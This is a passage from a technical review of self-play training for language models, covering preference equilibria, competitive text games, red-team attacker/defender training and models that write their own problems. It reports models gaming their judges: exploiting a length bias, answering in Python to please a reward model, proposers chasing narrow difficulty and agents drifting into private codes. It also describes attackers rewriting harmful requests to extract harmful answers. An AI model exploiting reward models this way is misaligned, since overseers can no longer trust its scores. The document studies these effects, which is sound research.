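
where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that an answer from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$.

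If the group sizes change slightly, from 30%, 35% and 35% to 36%, 32% and 32%, a model trained to maximise the score alone switches from always answering B to always answering A. The equilibrium barely moves, from 35% A, 35% B and 30% C to 32% A, 32% B and 36% C. Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium serves a divided population better. Their argument is reasonable for matters of taste, but less so for factual questions, where a model shouldn't vary its answer to reflect disagreement among raters. If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time.

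Munos and colleagues give another argument for comparing answers directly, which applies even when preferences aren't circular. A reward model's score for an answer depends on which answers it was compared with during training, and a training loop keeps producing new kinds of answers. The judgment of a model that compares two answers directly should depend less on where they came from.

### Self-play preference optimisation

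Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned the search for this equilibrium into a fine-tuning method, SPPO. Its ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big),$$

where $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is how often answer $y$ beats answers from the current model, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, the model writes five answers to each prompt, and the judge estimates each one's win rate by comparing it with the others. Training then uses the best and worst answers and minimises

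$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\right)\right)^2.$$

Each answer has its own target log-probability. For an answer that wins half its comparisons, the target stays at its current value, and for one that wins 80%, the target is $0.3\eta$ higher than its current value. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers in a pair, so training can reduce it by making the worse answer less likely without making the better one more likely.

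Wu and colleagues tested three rounds of SPPO on Mistral-7B, with 20,000 new prompts per round. PairRM, a small model (0.4 billion weights) trained on human preferences, judged the answers during training. They compared SPPO with repeated DPO and with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 Turbo also acting as the judge.

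| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |
| Repeated DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| Repeated IPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |

SPPO raised the win rate of the stronger Llama-3-8B from 22.9% to 38.8%. Its margin over DPO on Mistral is less certain than it appears in the table, because another team's publicly released model, trained with three rounds of DPO and the same judge, scored 26.4%.

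These results are good evidence that SPPO's loss holds up better over repeated rounds, but they provide little evidence about circular preferences. Wu and colleagues say that repeated IPO can also reach the equilibrium in theory, yet it did worst. SPPO's gain seems more likely to come from its separate targets for good and bad answers.

### Does the last model reach the equilibrium?

Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the models from $T$ rounds of SPPO approaches the equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, if the training in each round reaches its optimum. They keep only the last model in their experiments, as most users do, and the guarantee does not cover that model on its own.

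In the three-answer example, suppose the model answers A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against this model, C wins 57% of comparisons, A wins 50% and B wins 43%, so the update makes C more common. Once C dominates, B becomes the strongest reply, and once B dominates, A does. The model therefore circles the equal mix. The update formula implies that each exact step moves the model slightly further from that mix in KL divergence, even as the average over rounds approaches it.

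Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to avoid this. The opponent is a blend of the current and starting models, which keeps pulling the model back, and they prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of a slightly modified game. The proof assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of a neural network. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyzes more realistic policies, whose probabilities share parameters. It shows that simple self-play is equivalent to IPO on freshly generated answers and proves that its last policy also converges, but finds that the process may be unstable. Its remedy, Nash Prox, solves a series of easier games, each with a penalty for moving far from the current model.

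### The judge stays the same

In all these methods, the opponent improves from round to round while the judge stays the same. Unlike in a self-rewarding loop, the model's mistakes can't corrupt later judgments. But the equilibrium, the policy that no other policy beats, is only as good as the judge. If the judge prefers longer answers, the equilibrium policy will write long answers.

PairRM does seem to have this bias. When it compared the third-round models, it preferred IPO's to SPPO's, although GPT-4 Turbo rated IPO's much worse. Wu and colleagues think that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for longer responses. SPPO's responses grew less in length, but its gains were also narrower than the win rates suggest. On the six tests that Chen and colleagues used, its Mistral model's average rose from 65.7 to 66.8 in two rounds, then slipped to 66.4 in the third.

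After three rounds, using the judge, PairRM, to pick the best of 16 answers from the final Mistral model still raised the win rate from 28.5% to 32.1%, so more rounds might have helped on that benchmark.

*S-SPPO* (2026) tries to get better training signals from the same kind of judge, an off-the-shelf reward model. It adjusts the margin by which an answer wins or loses according to how similar in meaning the two answers are, so the size of the update doesn't depend only on the judge's confidence. The reward model still determines which answer wins, so the adjustment cannot correct cases where the worse answer wins.

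## Competitive games between copies of a model

Two copies of a language model can train by playing a text game against each other. A short program applies the rules and determines the winner, so the game needs no separate judge. Training then makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The games are zero-sum, with a reward of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, or 0 for both after a draw. Each game provides training data from both sides, and the opponent improves as the model does. Researchers usually build these loops in the hope that the skills the game rewards will carry over to mathematics and other reasoning, rather than out of interest in the game itself.

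### Adversarial Taboo

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2024) uses Adversarial Taboo, a conversation game about a secret word. The attacker knows the word and, without saying it first, tries to steer the defender into saying it. The defender tries to work out the word and may announce a guess, which wins the game if it is right and loses it if it is wrong. If the defender neither says the word nor announces a guess within a few turns, the game is a draw. A program can determine the result by searching the text for the word.

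The open models in the experiment could not follow these rules reliably, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on games that GPT-4 had played against itself. The models then went through three rounds of self-play, with target words from a list of 50,000 common ones. Training used only the winner's moves, much as STaR uses only the attempts that reach the right answer, along with ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the models' general abilities.

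Llama 2 7B averaged 49.2 on eight tests, mostly of reasoning. Its average rose to 50.2 after training to imitate GPT-4, and to 52.6 after self-play. But the model trained to imitate GPT-4 reached 51.2 with extra instruction-following examples and no self-play, so self-play itself probably added about 1.4 points. The same comparison for the larger Baichuan-2 13B gives a gain of about one point.

Cheng and colleagues also tried two cooperative guessing games, and both left Llama 2 slightly worse than it started. They take this as evidence that competition matters, but the results are less clear. In Twenty Questions, one of the two games, the imitation stage caused the decline, and self-play then added 1.4 points, about as much as it added in Taboo.

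### SPIRAL

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) dropped the imitation stage in *SPIRAL* and trained a model on three games, with the model playing both seats. Tic-tac-toe needs spatial reasoning. Kuhn Poker, a version of poker with only three cards, one for each player and one left over, needs reasoning about probability. In Simple Negotiation, two players who value goods such as wheat and wood differently trade with each other, each trying to end up with the more valuable collection. Training lasted 400 steps of 128 samples each.

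The two seats are not equally good. Late in training, the first player won about 62% of games against its own copy, so its average reward was about +0.25 and the second player's was −0.25. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the rewards for each game $G$ and seat $p$, and trains on

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p},$$

where $R_p$ is the result for that seat. A win from the better seat then counts +0.75 and a loss −1.25, while a win from the worse seat counts +1.25 and a loss −0.75. Like GRPO's baseline, this one leaves the average update unchanged but makes the updates much less noisy. When the researchers removed it, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its maths accuracy fell from 35% to 12%.

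The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights and no instruction training. The score is an average over eight tests, six of them in mathematics.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 25,000 games won by a stronger model | 39.7% |
| Kuhn Poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6% |
| Kuhn Poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4% |
| Kuhn Poker against itself | 43.4% |
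| All three games against itself | 44.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths problems | 46.0% |
| Maths problems first, then all three games | 47.9% |

Repeating the three-game run with different random seeds changed the average by only about half a point. The ten-point gain nearly matches the gain from training on actual maths problems, even though the games contain no mathematics beyond simple arithmetic.

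Self-play also did far better than play against a fixed opponent. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the model finding the fixed opponent's weaknesses, after which it stops learning anything more general. They point out that the model's win rate against Gemini climbed from 0% to 62.5%, while in self-play it stayed between 50% and 52%. The self-play figure is weak evidence, because the opponent was the same model from 16 steps earlier and the two were bound to be nearly equal. The initial 0% win rate may also explain the difference, because a player that loses every game gets −1 every time, the baseline settles at −1, and the updates vanish. A copy of the model is a useful opponent from the first step because the model wins about half its games.

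The model became a better player. Its average win rate on the three games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which it had not trained against, rose from 18% to 47%. On larger versions of the games that it had never seen, such as tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, its average win rate rose from 11% to 36%, compared with 18% for the model that had imitated a stronger player.

### Is it the game, or more reinforcement learning?

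Liu, Yu and colleagues think the games teach habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in games and in maths solutions, and late in training it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These habits became more common as the maths scores rose, which is suggestive but doesn't show that the model learned them from the games.

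Part of the gain probably comes from a simpler skill, finishing a line of reasoning and giving a usable answer, which would help on almost any test. At the start of training, the average game lasted 1.7 moves. Winning at tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so many games must have ended because the model made an illegal or unreadable move. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. Learning to give usable answers would also explain why the two Qwen base models gained about ten points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to answer questions, gained only two.

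The result has also been hard to reproduce. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran SPIRAL's published code on the same base model and measured 45% on the 2023 AMC problems, against 50% for the untrained model. SPIRAL had reported a rise from 42% to 62%. The test has only 40 problems, so 45% and 50% are two problems apart. The rerun may also have been much shorter, since *Stratagem* reports about 30 GPU-hours per training run and SPIRAL used about 200. Still, the rerun is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect.

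Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding only wins teaches rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen" as readily as it teaches a player to list the cases and compute an expected value. Their method has GPT-4 score how abstract the reasoning in each game is and multiplies the game's reward by that score. It adds a smaller reward for reasoning that develops over the game. With these changes, the AMC score reached 60%. Because the multiplication also applies to lost games, abstract reasoning that loses gets a larger penalty than a rule of thumb that loses. The method also loses much of the original appeal of self-play, since a stronger outside model helps decide what counts as good play.

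*GameSmith* (2026) is the best test of whether games offer something that other training data doesn't. Li, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write new zero-sum games, and kept a game only if a second model, working from the same written rules, produced a program with the same outcomes. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on games that the larger Qwen3-32B played against itself, and compared the results with those from fine-tuning on other data from the same teacher, with the same budget. The scores are averages over 13 tests.

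| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| The teacher's play in the three SPIRAL games | 60.6% |
| The teacher's reasoning on tasks that are not games | 60.8% |
| The teacher's play in the generated games | 62.5% |
| Generated games, then the student's own self-play | 64.9% |

Data from non-game tasks gave about 15 points, compared with 17 from the generated games. The student's own self-play, the only part that counts as self-training, added 2.4 points. Games therefore look like a good substitute for collections of problems with stored answers, which is useful where those are scarce. There is little evidence that competition teaches something that other training doesn't, though SPIRAL's gain of about two points on top of maths training offers slight support.

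### One copy writes prompts to defeat the other

Kuba and colleagues applied the same idea to ordinary requests, where no rules decide the winner. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of the model is the proposer and writes a prompt $q$. The other copy, the solver, writes an answer $a$, and a separate reward model gives the pair a score $R(q,a)$. The solver wants a high score and the proposer a low one:

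$$\min_{\pi_{\text{prop}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{sol}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\pi_{\text{prop}},\;a\sim\pi_{\text{sol}}}\big[R(q,a)\big].$$

In practice, the solver answers each prompt several times. Each answer's training signal is its score minus the average score for that prompt, as in GRPO. The proposer's signal for a prompt is the average score over all prompts minus that prompt's average. If three prompts had average scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the proposer's signals would be −0.3, 0 and +0.3.

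To keep the proposer from winning with gibberish, the method charges it

$$\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q)}$$

for each prompt, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model would almost never write gibberish, so if training made some nonsensical string a million times more likely, the charge would be 13.8$\beta$. The solver pays the same kind of charge on its answers.

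In some runs, the penalty did not prevent what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most prompts in Python, even when no one had asked for code. They fixed this by having the frozen model rate each prompt and answer on seven qualities, such as clarity and helpfulness, and adding the rating to both players' rewards. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because both players gain from a sensible exchange.

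Even so, the example prompts drifted towards impossible tasks. After 500 steps, the proposer generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against the original model. The original model would win about a third of comparisons with itself, because the researchers assume that wins, ties and losses are equally likely in that case.

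| Method | Starting from the untrained model | Starting from the GRPO-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on an existing set of prompts | 40.9% | – |
| Self-play, zero-sum version | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality rating | 40.6% | 43.1% |

Self-play thus matched training on an existing set of prompts, which makes it useful when no such set is available. The extra 2.2 points in the last column are less impressive, because they come mostly from one group of about 80 conversational prompts out of 805, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Results got worse on another group, of typical chatbot queries. The ICLR 2026 version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* adds tests in mathematics and coding and reports improvement there too. All of this training still depended indirectly on human data, since the reward model had learned from human preferences, and Kuba and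 colleagues note that the quality of its scores limits how good the solver can get.

### Attackers and defenders

Safety training suits a competitive game because people who try to get harmful answers out of a model adapt to its defences. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites a given harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. A separate safety classifier then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

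The defender earns reward for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite reward, so it gains when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Because the defender loses reward for refusing harmless requests, it can't win by refusing everything. The attacker also earns reward for keeping the original request's intent.

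Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt is safe in the reward model's judgment. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores 0. The defender can guarantee itself 0 by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt drew an answer with a negative score, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the defender below 0, which contradicts the equilibrium. The result doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

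The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In two of the runs, the model also trained on ordinary requests paired with the starting model's answers, to keep its general writing from getting worse.

| Training | Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 9.4% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
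| Both sides | 5.4% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with ordinary requests | 12.2% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Both sides, with ordinary requests | 8.0% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

The model became safer without refusing many more harmless requests, although on a second, harder set the share it answered fell from 99.2% to 96.9%. It stayed helpful only when training included the ordinary requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost more helpfulness even with those requests included. Its harmful answers fell from 23.7% to 9.4%, but the share of harder harmless requests it answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

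When only the defender learned, it quickly became almost perfect against the fixed set of attacks but did worse than the self-play model on new ones. When only the attacker learned, against a frozen defender, it found a type of attack that worked and repeated it for 86% of its output, while no type exceeded 30% in self-play. This is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that it matters whether the opponent also learns, because both one-sided controls failed in the way the theory predicts. Self-play still fell far short of the theorem's guarantee. When a stronger model planned attacks over several turns, they succeeded 66% of the time after self-play, down from 76%.

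### Does competition keep producing growth?

In a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, a Nash equilibrium always exists, and a player who follows it averages at least the game's value against any opponent. Simple learning rules are known to approach this equilibrium when the game is zero-sum and each player keeps finding good replies to the other's past play. Even then, the guarantee usually covers the average of all the versions, as with SPPO, while researchers keep the last one. Language-model training meets these conditions only loosely. It estimates good replies from a limited number of games, and a change that improves play in one position can worsen it in another because the model uses the same weights for both.

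Learning would also stop at the equilibrium. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw, so both players get 0, the baseline is 0, and every update is 0. Liu, Yu and colleagues saw SPIRAL's gains begin to level off in longer runs, though they don't establish why. This kind of loop needs new games to keep going, and in GameSmith the transfer to reasoning tests grew with the number of game families. But all of those games came from three templates, so the supply of new games is limited too.

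Self-play has a worse end point when one copy of the model, the proposer, writes problems for the other to solve. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that the proposer can win by concentrating on one narrow source of difficulty. Once the solver can't improve on it any further, learning stops, but the proposer still gets its reward. More self-play brings the proposer closer to this strategy, whereas in chess it brings both sides closer to perfect play. Many loops avoid this by rewarding the proposer for problems of moderate difficulty.

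### Private codes and drifting language

A model can win a language game without using good English. Suppose two copies of a model divide some books and hats, and both learn that "hat hat" means "you take the books". The code earns them as much as a polite sentence would, so the reward gives them no reason to return to plain language. Such codes are most likely to develop when the players gain from understanding each other. In a purely competitive game, a player has little reason to share a code with its opponent, but the reward doesn't favor ordinary language either. The same 2025 paper on software agents argues that extended self-play would probably drift away from human language even if it started from a model trained on human text.

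Researchers training agents to negotiate faced the problem of drift from human language well before current language models. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) trained agents on dialogues between people and then to get better deals. They negotiated better, but the paper left open how to make their messages more varied without moving away from human language. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) used the same dialogues and tracked the reward, how often the agents reached a deal, how varied their messages were, and perplexity, a measure of how closely their language matched people's. Its agents trained against a fixed simulated partner that had learned to imitate people. This should discourage private codes, because a fixed partner can't learn one.

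*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) used the same negotiation game but changed the payoffs so that the players either shared a goal or competed directly. Self-play made the dialogues less varied, and the researchers saw no sign that the models learned high-level strategy or negotiating tactics from it.

Current methods limit drift by penalising distance from an earlier model, as in Language Self-Play, or by mixing in ordinary data, as in Self-RedTeam. Adversarial Taboo uses both. SPIRAL's main runs used neither. Liu, Yu and colleagues evaluated the SPIRAL models on games and reasoning tests, so their results don't show whether the models' ordinary writing got worse.

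## Models that write their own training problems

A self-training loop gradually uses up a fixed set of problems, because under GRPO the solver learns nothing from problems it always gets right or always gets wrong. A proposer can replace those problems with new ones as the solver improves. The new problems should be slightly too hard for the solver to get right reliably, and the loop needs a way to check the answers.

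### Where the idea comes from

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trace this kind of loop to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 2000s, in which one agent invents questions for another to answer. In asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, two copies of an agent, Alice and Bob, act in the same simulated environment. Alice moves around and changes things, and Bob then has to undo what she did or repeat it. Bob's reward is higher the faster he finishes. If Alice took $t_A$ steps and Bob took $t_B$, Alice's reward is proportional to

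$$\max(0,\; t_B - t_A).$$

Alice therefore gets the most reward from tasks that are quick for her and slow for Bob. Once Bob has learned a task, Alice no longer gets rewarded for it and has to find another. She has just done each task she sets, so Bob's version is possible too, as long as the environment lets him reset or reverse her actions.

Regret-based curricula deal with impossible tasks in another way. In a 2020 method from Dennis and colleagues, a designer network builds environments, such as mazes, and two agents attempt each one. The designer's reward is the second agent's score minus the learner's, which estimates the learner's regret, or how far it fell short of the best possible score. The designer gets no reward for a maze with no way out, because both agents fail, or for a trivial maze, because both succeed. It is rewarded only for mazes that can be solved but that the learner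 hasn't yet solved.

A language model can write a question that it can't answer, or one that has no answer, so Alice's guarantee doesn't hold for text and the answer has to come from another source.

### Absolute Zero

In Absolute Zero, a single model writes and solves programming puzzles, and a Python interpreter works out the answers. Each puzzle starts as a program, an input and the program's output for that input. One program from the training run replaces 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 2, 3, 1, 0 and 4 respectively, then adds up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. Such a program can produce three types of task.

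- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input [1, 2, 3], and has to predict the output, 4.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output 4, and has to find an input that produces it. [1, 2, 3] is correct, and so are [4] and [0, 0].
- **Induction:** the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also gives the right outputs for inputs it hasn't seen.

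For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input. Python runs the program and records the output, so the stored answer is correct even if the model couldn't have worked it out. Python also applies the data gate, the rule that decides which proposed problems may enter the training set. A program has to run without errors, avoid a list of forbidden modules, and give the same output when run twice. Python also checks the solver's answers. For abduction, it runs the program on the solver's input and compares the result with the recorded output, so any input that produces that output counts as correct.

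Induction is less clear-cut because many programs can fit the same examples. In the number-replacing puzzle, the solver sees five pairs, just enough to work out the whole replacement table if it guesses that the program replaces each number and adds up the results. A program that fits those five pairs differently can fail on the five hidden ones. The description is supposed to narrow the choice, but here it specifies only that the function takes a list of integers and returns one integer.

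Training starts from one puzzle, a program that returns its input unchanged. When the model proposes a deduction or abduction task, its prompt contains six earlier puzzles and asks for something different. The solver then attempts each new puzzle eight times. If $\bar r$ is the share of correct attempts, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

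The proposer gets the highest reward, 0.875, for a puzzle that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, but it can't arrange for exactly one success. If the solver's chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt is $p$, the average reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$, because the reward is 0 instead of 1 when all eight attempts fail. This average peaks at about 0.65 when $p$ is 26%. When $p$ is 1%, it is only 0.07, so the formula discourages nearly impossible puzzles as well as easy ones.

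The same weights learn from both proposing and solving three types of task. Typical rewards differ among the six combinations of role and task type, so the algorithm subtracts each combination's average reward from its rewards.

The table gives average scores on three coding tests and six maths tests for models with 7 billion weights. Open-Reasoner-Zero and CodeR1 were trained with reinforcement learning on existing problems.

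| Model | Existing training problems | Code | Maths | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

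The Coder version had the highest average score among the 7-billion-weight models that Zhao and colleagues compared, and its maths score rose by 15 points although it trained only on programs. It still scored lower on maths than the best models trained on maths problems. The comparison is also imprecise, because the models began from different versions of Qwen2.5.

Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer in a usable form, as in SPIRAL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard version trained to follow instructions, scored 46.7 on the same average, almost exactly what the base model scored after Absolute Zero training. That is still a good result, since the Instruct version was trained on over a million examples.

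Larger Coder models gained more. Those with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out much weaker on these tests, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems.

It's less clear how much the proposer's reward contributed. When Zhao and colleagues trained the plain Qwen2.5-7B only to solve puzzles, not to propose them, it reached 45.4, so 5.6 points of the 7-point gain didn't depend on the reward for proposing. Removing the earlier puzzles from the prompt lowered the average from 46.8 to 43.8, and using only deduction tasks lowered it to 43.3. In this experiment, variety among the puzzles mattered more than training the proposer to aim for the right difficulty.

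### R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them separately. A code interpreter can't answer a maths question written in ordinary words, so *R-Zero* uses the solver's majority vote as the answer. Each round has five steps.

1. The proposer trains for five steps with GRPO while the solver stays frozen.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions.
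3. The solver answers each question ten times, and the vote sets the label.
4. A filter keeps only the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
5. The solver trains for 15 steps with GRPO, with these labels as the answer key.

In the first step, the proposer's reward depends on the share $p$ of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one:

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac12\right|.$$

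If all the answers agree, the reward is 0, and if half of them agree, it is 1. Huang and colleagues justify this with a learning-theory result that the distance between a solver and an ideal one is at least proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = \tfrac12$. But in that result, $p$ is the solver's chance of being right. R-Zero instead uses the share of answers that match the most common one, which is the same thing only if the most common answer is correct.

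The table works through made-up questions, with eight answers to each instead of ten to keep the fractions simple. The ambiguous question is "A bag holds five red and three blue marbles. How many draws does it take to get a blue one?" The answer could be 6 draws to be certain, 2.25 on average or 1 with luck.

| Question | The solver's eight answers | Agreeing | Reward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
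| Clear and easy | 8 right | 8 | 0 | Right |
| Clear and fairly hard | 6 right, 2 different errors | 6 | 0.5 | Right |
| Clear and hard | 4 right, 4 different errors | 4 | 1 | Right |
| Clear, with a common trap | 4 with the same error, 2 right, 2 other errors | 4 | 1 | Wrong |
| Ambiguous | 4 say 6, 3 say 2.25, 1 says 1 | 4 | 1 | One reading of three |

Ambiguous questions earn as much reward as hard ones, and so do questions on which the solver usually makes the same mistake. All three also pass a filter that keeps questions on which about half of the solver's answers agree. Hard questions are useful for training, but questions that draw a common mistake reinforce it, as in other loops that train on votes, and ambiguous ones teach the solver to favour one reading of a badly worded sentence. Huang and colleagues point out that the filter removes many ill-posed questions because hardly any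 of the solver's answers to them agree. This works for a question with ten possible readings but not for one with two or three.

Absolute Zero also bases the proposer's reward on how often the solver succeeds, but it checks the solver's answers by running Python. If the solver always gives the same wrong output for a puzzle, the proposer gets no reward.

R-Zero's reward has a second term that discourages repetition. Without it, a proposer that found one question with a high reward could keep rewriting it with different numbers. R-Zero groups questions that share many word sequences and reduces the reward of each question by its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 128 questions, 32 near-copies would each lose 0.25. It compares only the wording of questions, and only within the same batch.

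The results below are averages over seven maths tests after three rounds. The table gives a range where the paper reports slightly different averages in different places.

| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.6 | 48.6–49.2 |
| R-Zero with an untrained proposer | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.7 |
| R-Zero | 49.1–49.9 | 53.7–54.7 |

R-Zero scored higher than Absolute Zero on both models, but it trains models on maths questions, while Absolute Zero trains them on programs and relies on the skill transferring to maths. On three tests of general reasoning, R-Zero led by about two points on the smaller model, and the two methods were level on the larger one.

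Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, accounting for more than half of the smaller model's gain. Without the repetition penalty, the smaller model's maths average fell by about three points. Without the filter, the model lost nearly two points in maths and almost all of its gain in general reasoning.

Huang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on maths problems with human labels. It averaged 50.6 on the same seven tests, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero, so questions and labels that the model made itself were nearly as useful as human ones at this scale. Training with R-Zero first and then on the labelled problems beat training on the labelled problems alone by 2.35 points. This suggests that such a loop could be useful before ordinary training, even where labelled data exists.

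The labels were often wrong. GPT-4o's answers to the questions that passed the filter matched 79% of the labels in the first round and 63% in the third, and the solver's scores fell with more rounds. When one set of weights played both roles instead of two separate copies, label accuracy was lower from the start and maths scores peaked after a single round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its labels come from the interpreter, so overconfidence can't corrupt them.

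### Topics, conjectures and open-ended tasks

Self-Questioning Language Models, a 2025 method from Lili Chen and colleagues, starts with even less than R-Zero's general instruction to write hard maths questions. *LongZero* (2026) describes it as asymmetric self-play from a single topic prompt, such as a request for algebra word problems. The proposer is rewarded for questions that are neither too easy nor too hard, and the solver's reward comes from a majority vote. For programming tasks, the proposer also writes tests, and the loop runs the solver's code against them. Running tests is a stronger check than a vote but a weaker one than Absolute Zero's, because the model can write a test with the wrong expected output.

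The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma presented in 2025, is one of the Lean provers that generate their own statements to prove. It trains its conjecturer on statements that the current prover can barely prove, and its prover on proofs that Lean accepts. An earlier system, Minimo, trained a conjecturer and a prover together in a similar way.

Formal statements avoid both of the problems in the marble example. Each has exactly one meaning, and a false one earns no reward because no proof of it will pass. But a statement may be hard to prove only because it is long and cluttered, and rewarding the conjecturer for difficulty does not discourage such statements.

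| Loop | Source of the verdict | What a false or unsolvable problem earns the proposer | What an ambiguous problem earns the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | Nothing | Possible only in induction, where it can earn a reward |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | Up to the full reward | Up to the full reward |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Majority vote, or tests the proposer wrote | A reward if the answers split | A reward if the answers split |
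| STP | Lean | Nothing | Cannot arise |

None of these checks suits creative writing or conversation, and Huang and colleagues list such tasks as a limitation of R-Zero. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play without outside data to these open-ended tasks. *J-Zero* (2026) aims to cover tasks with and without checkable answers by training a judge alongside the proposer and the solver. It uses predefined preference pairs, so what counts as a good answer depends partly on the choice of pairs.

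### Starting from random weights

Nearly all of these loops begin with a model already trained on a large part of the web. Papers often describe the loops as using "zero data", but the phrase refers only to the training after this first stage. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the first stage too in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They started two small networks, a generator and a learner, from random weights and trained them only on what the generator produced.

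The generator writes programs in a minimal language whose basic instructions only move along a tape of bytes, change the bytes, loop, read and print. The language can express any computation, and every string of instructions runs. Each program receives some random input, so the same program can print different sequences. The learner has no access to the programs. It trains on the printed bytes by predicting the next one, as an ordinary language model does with text.

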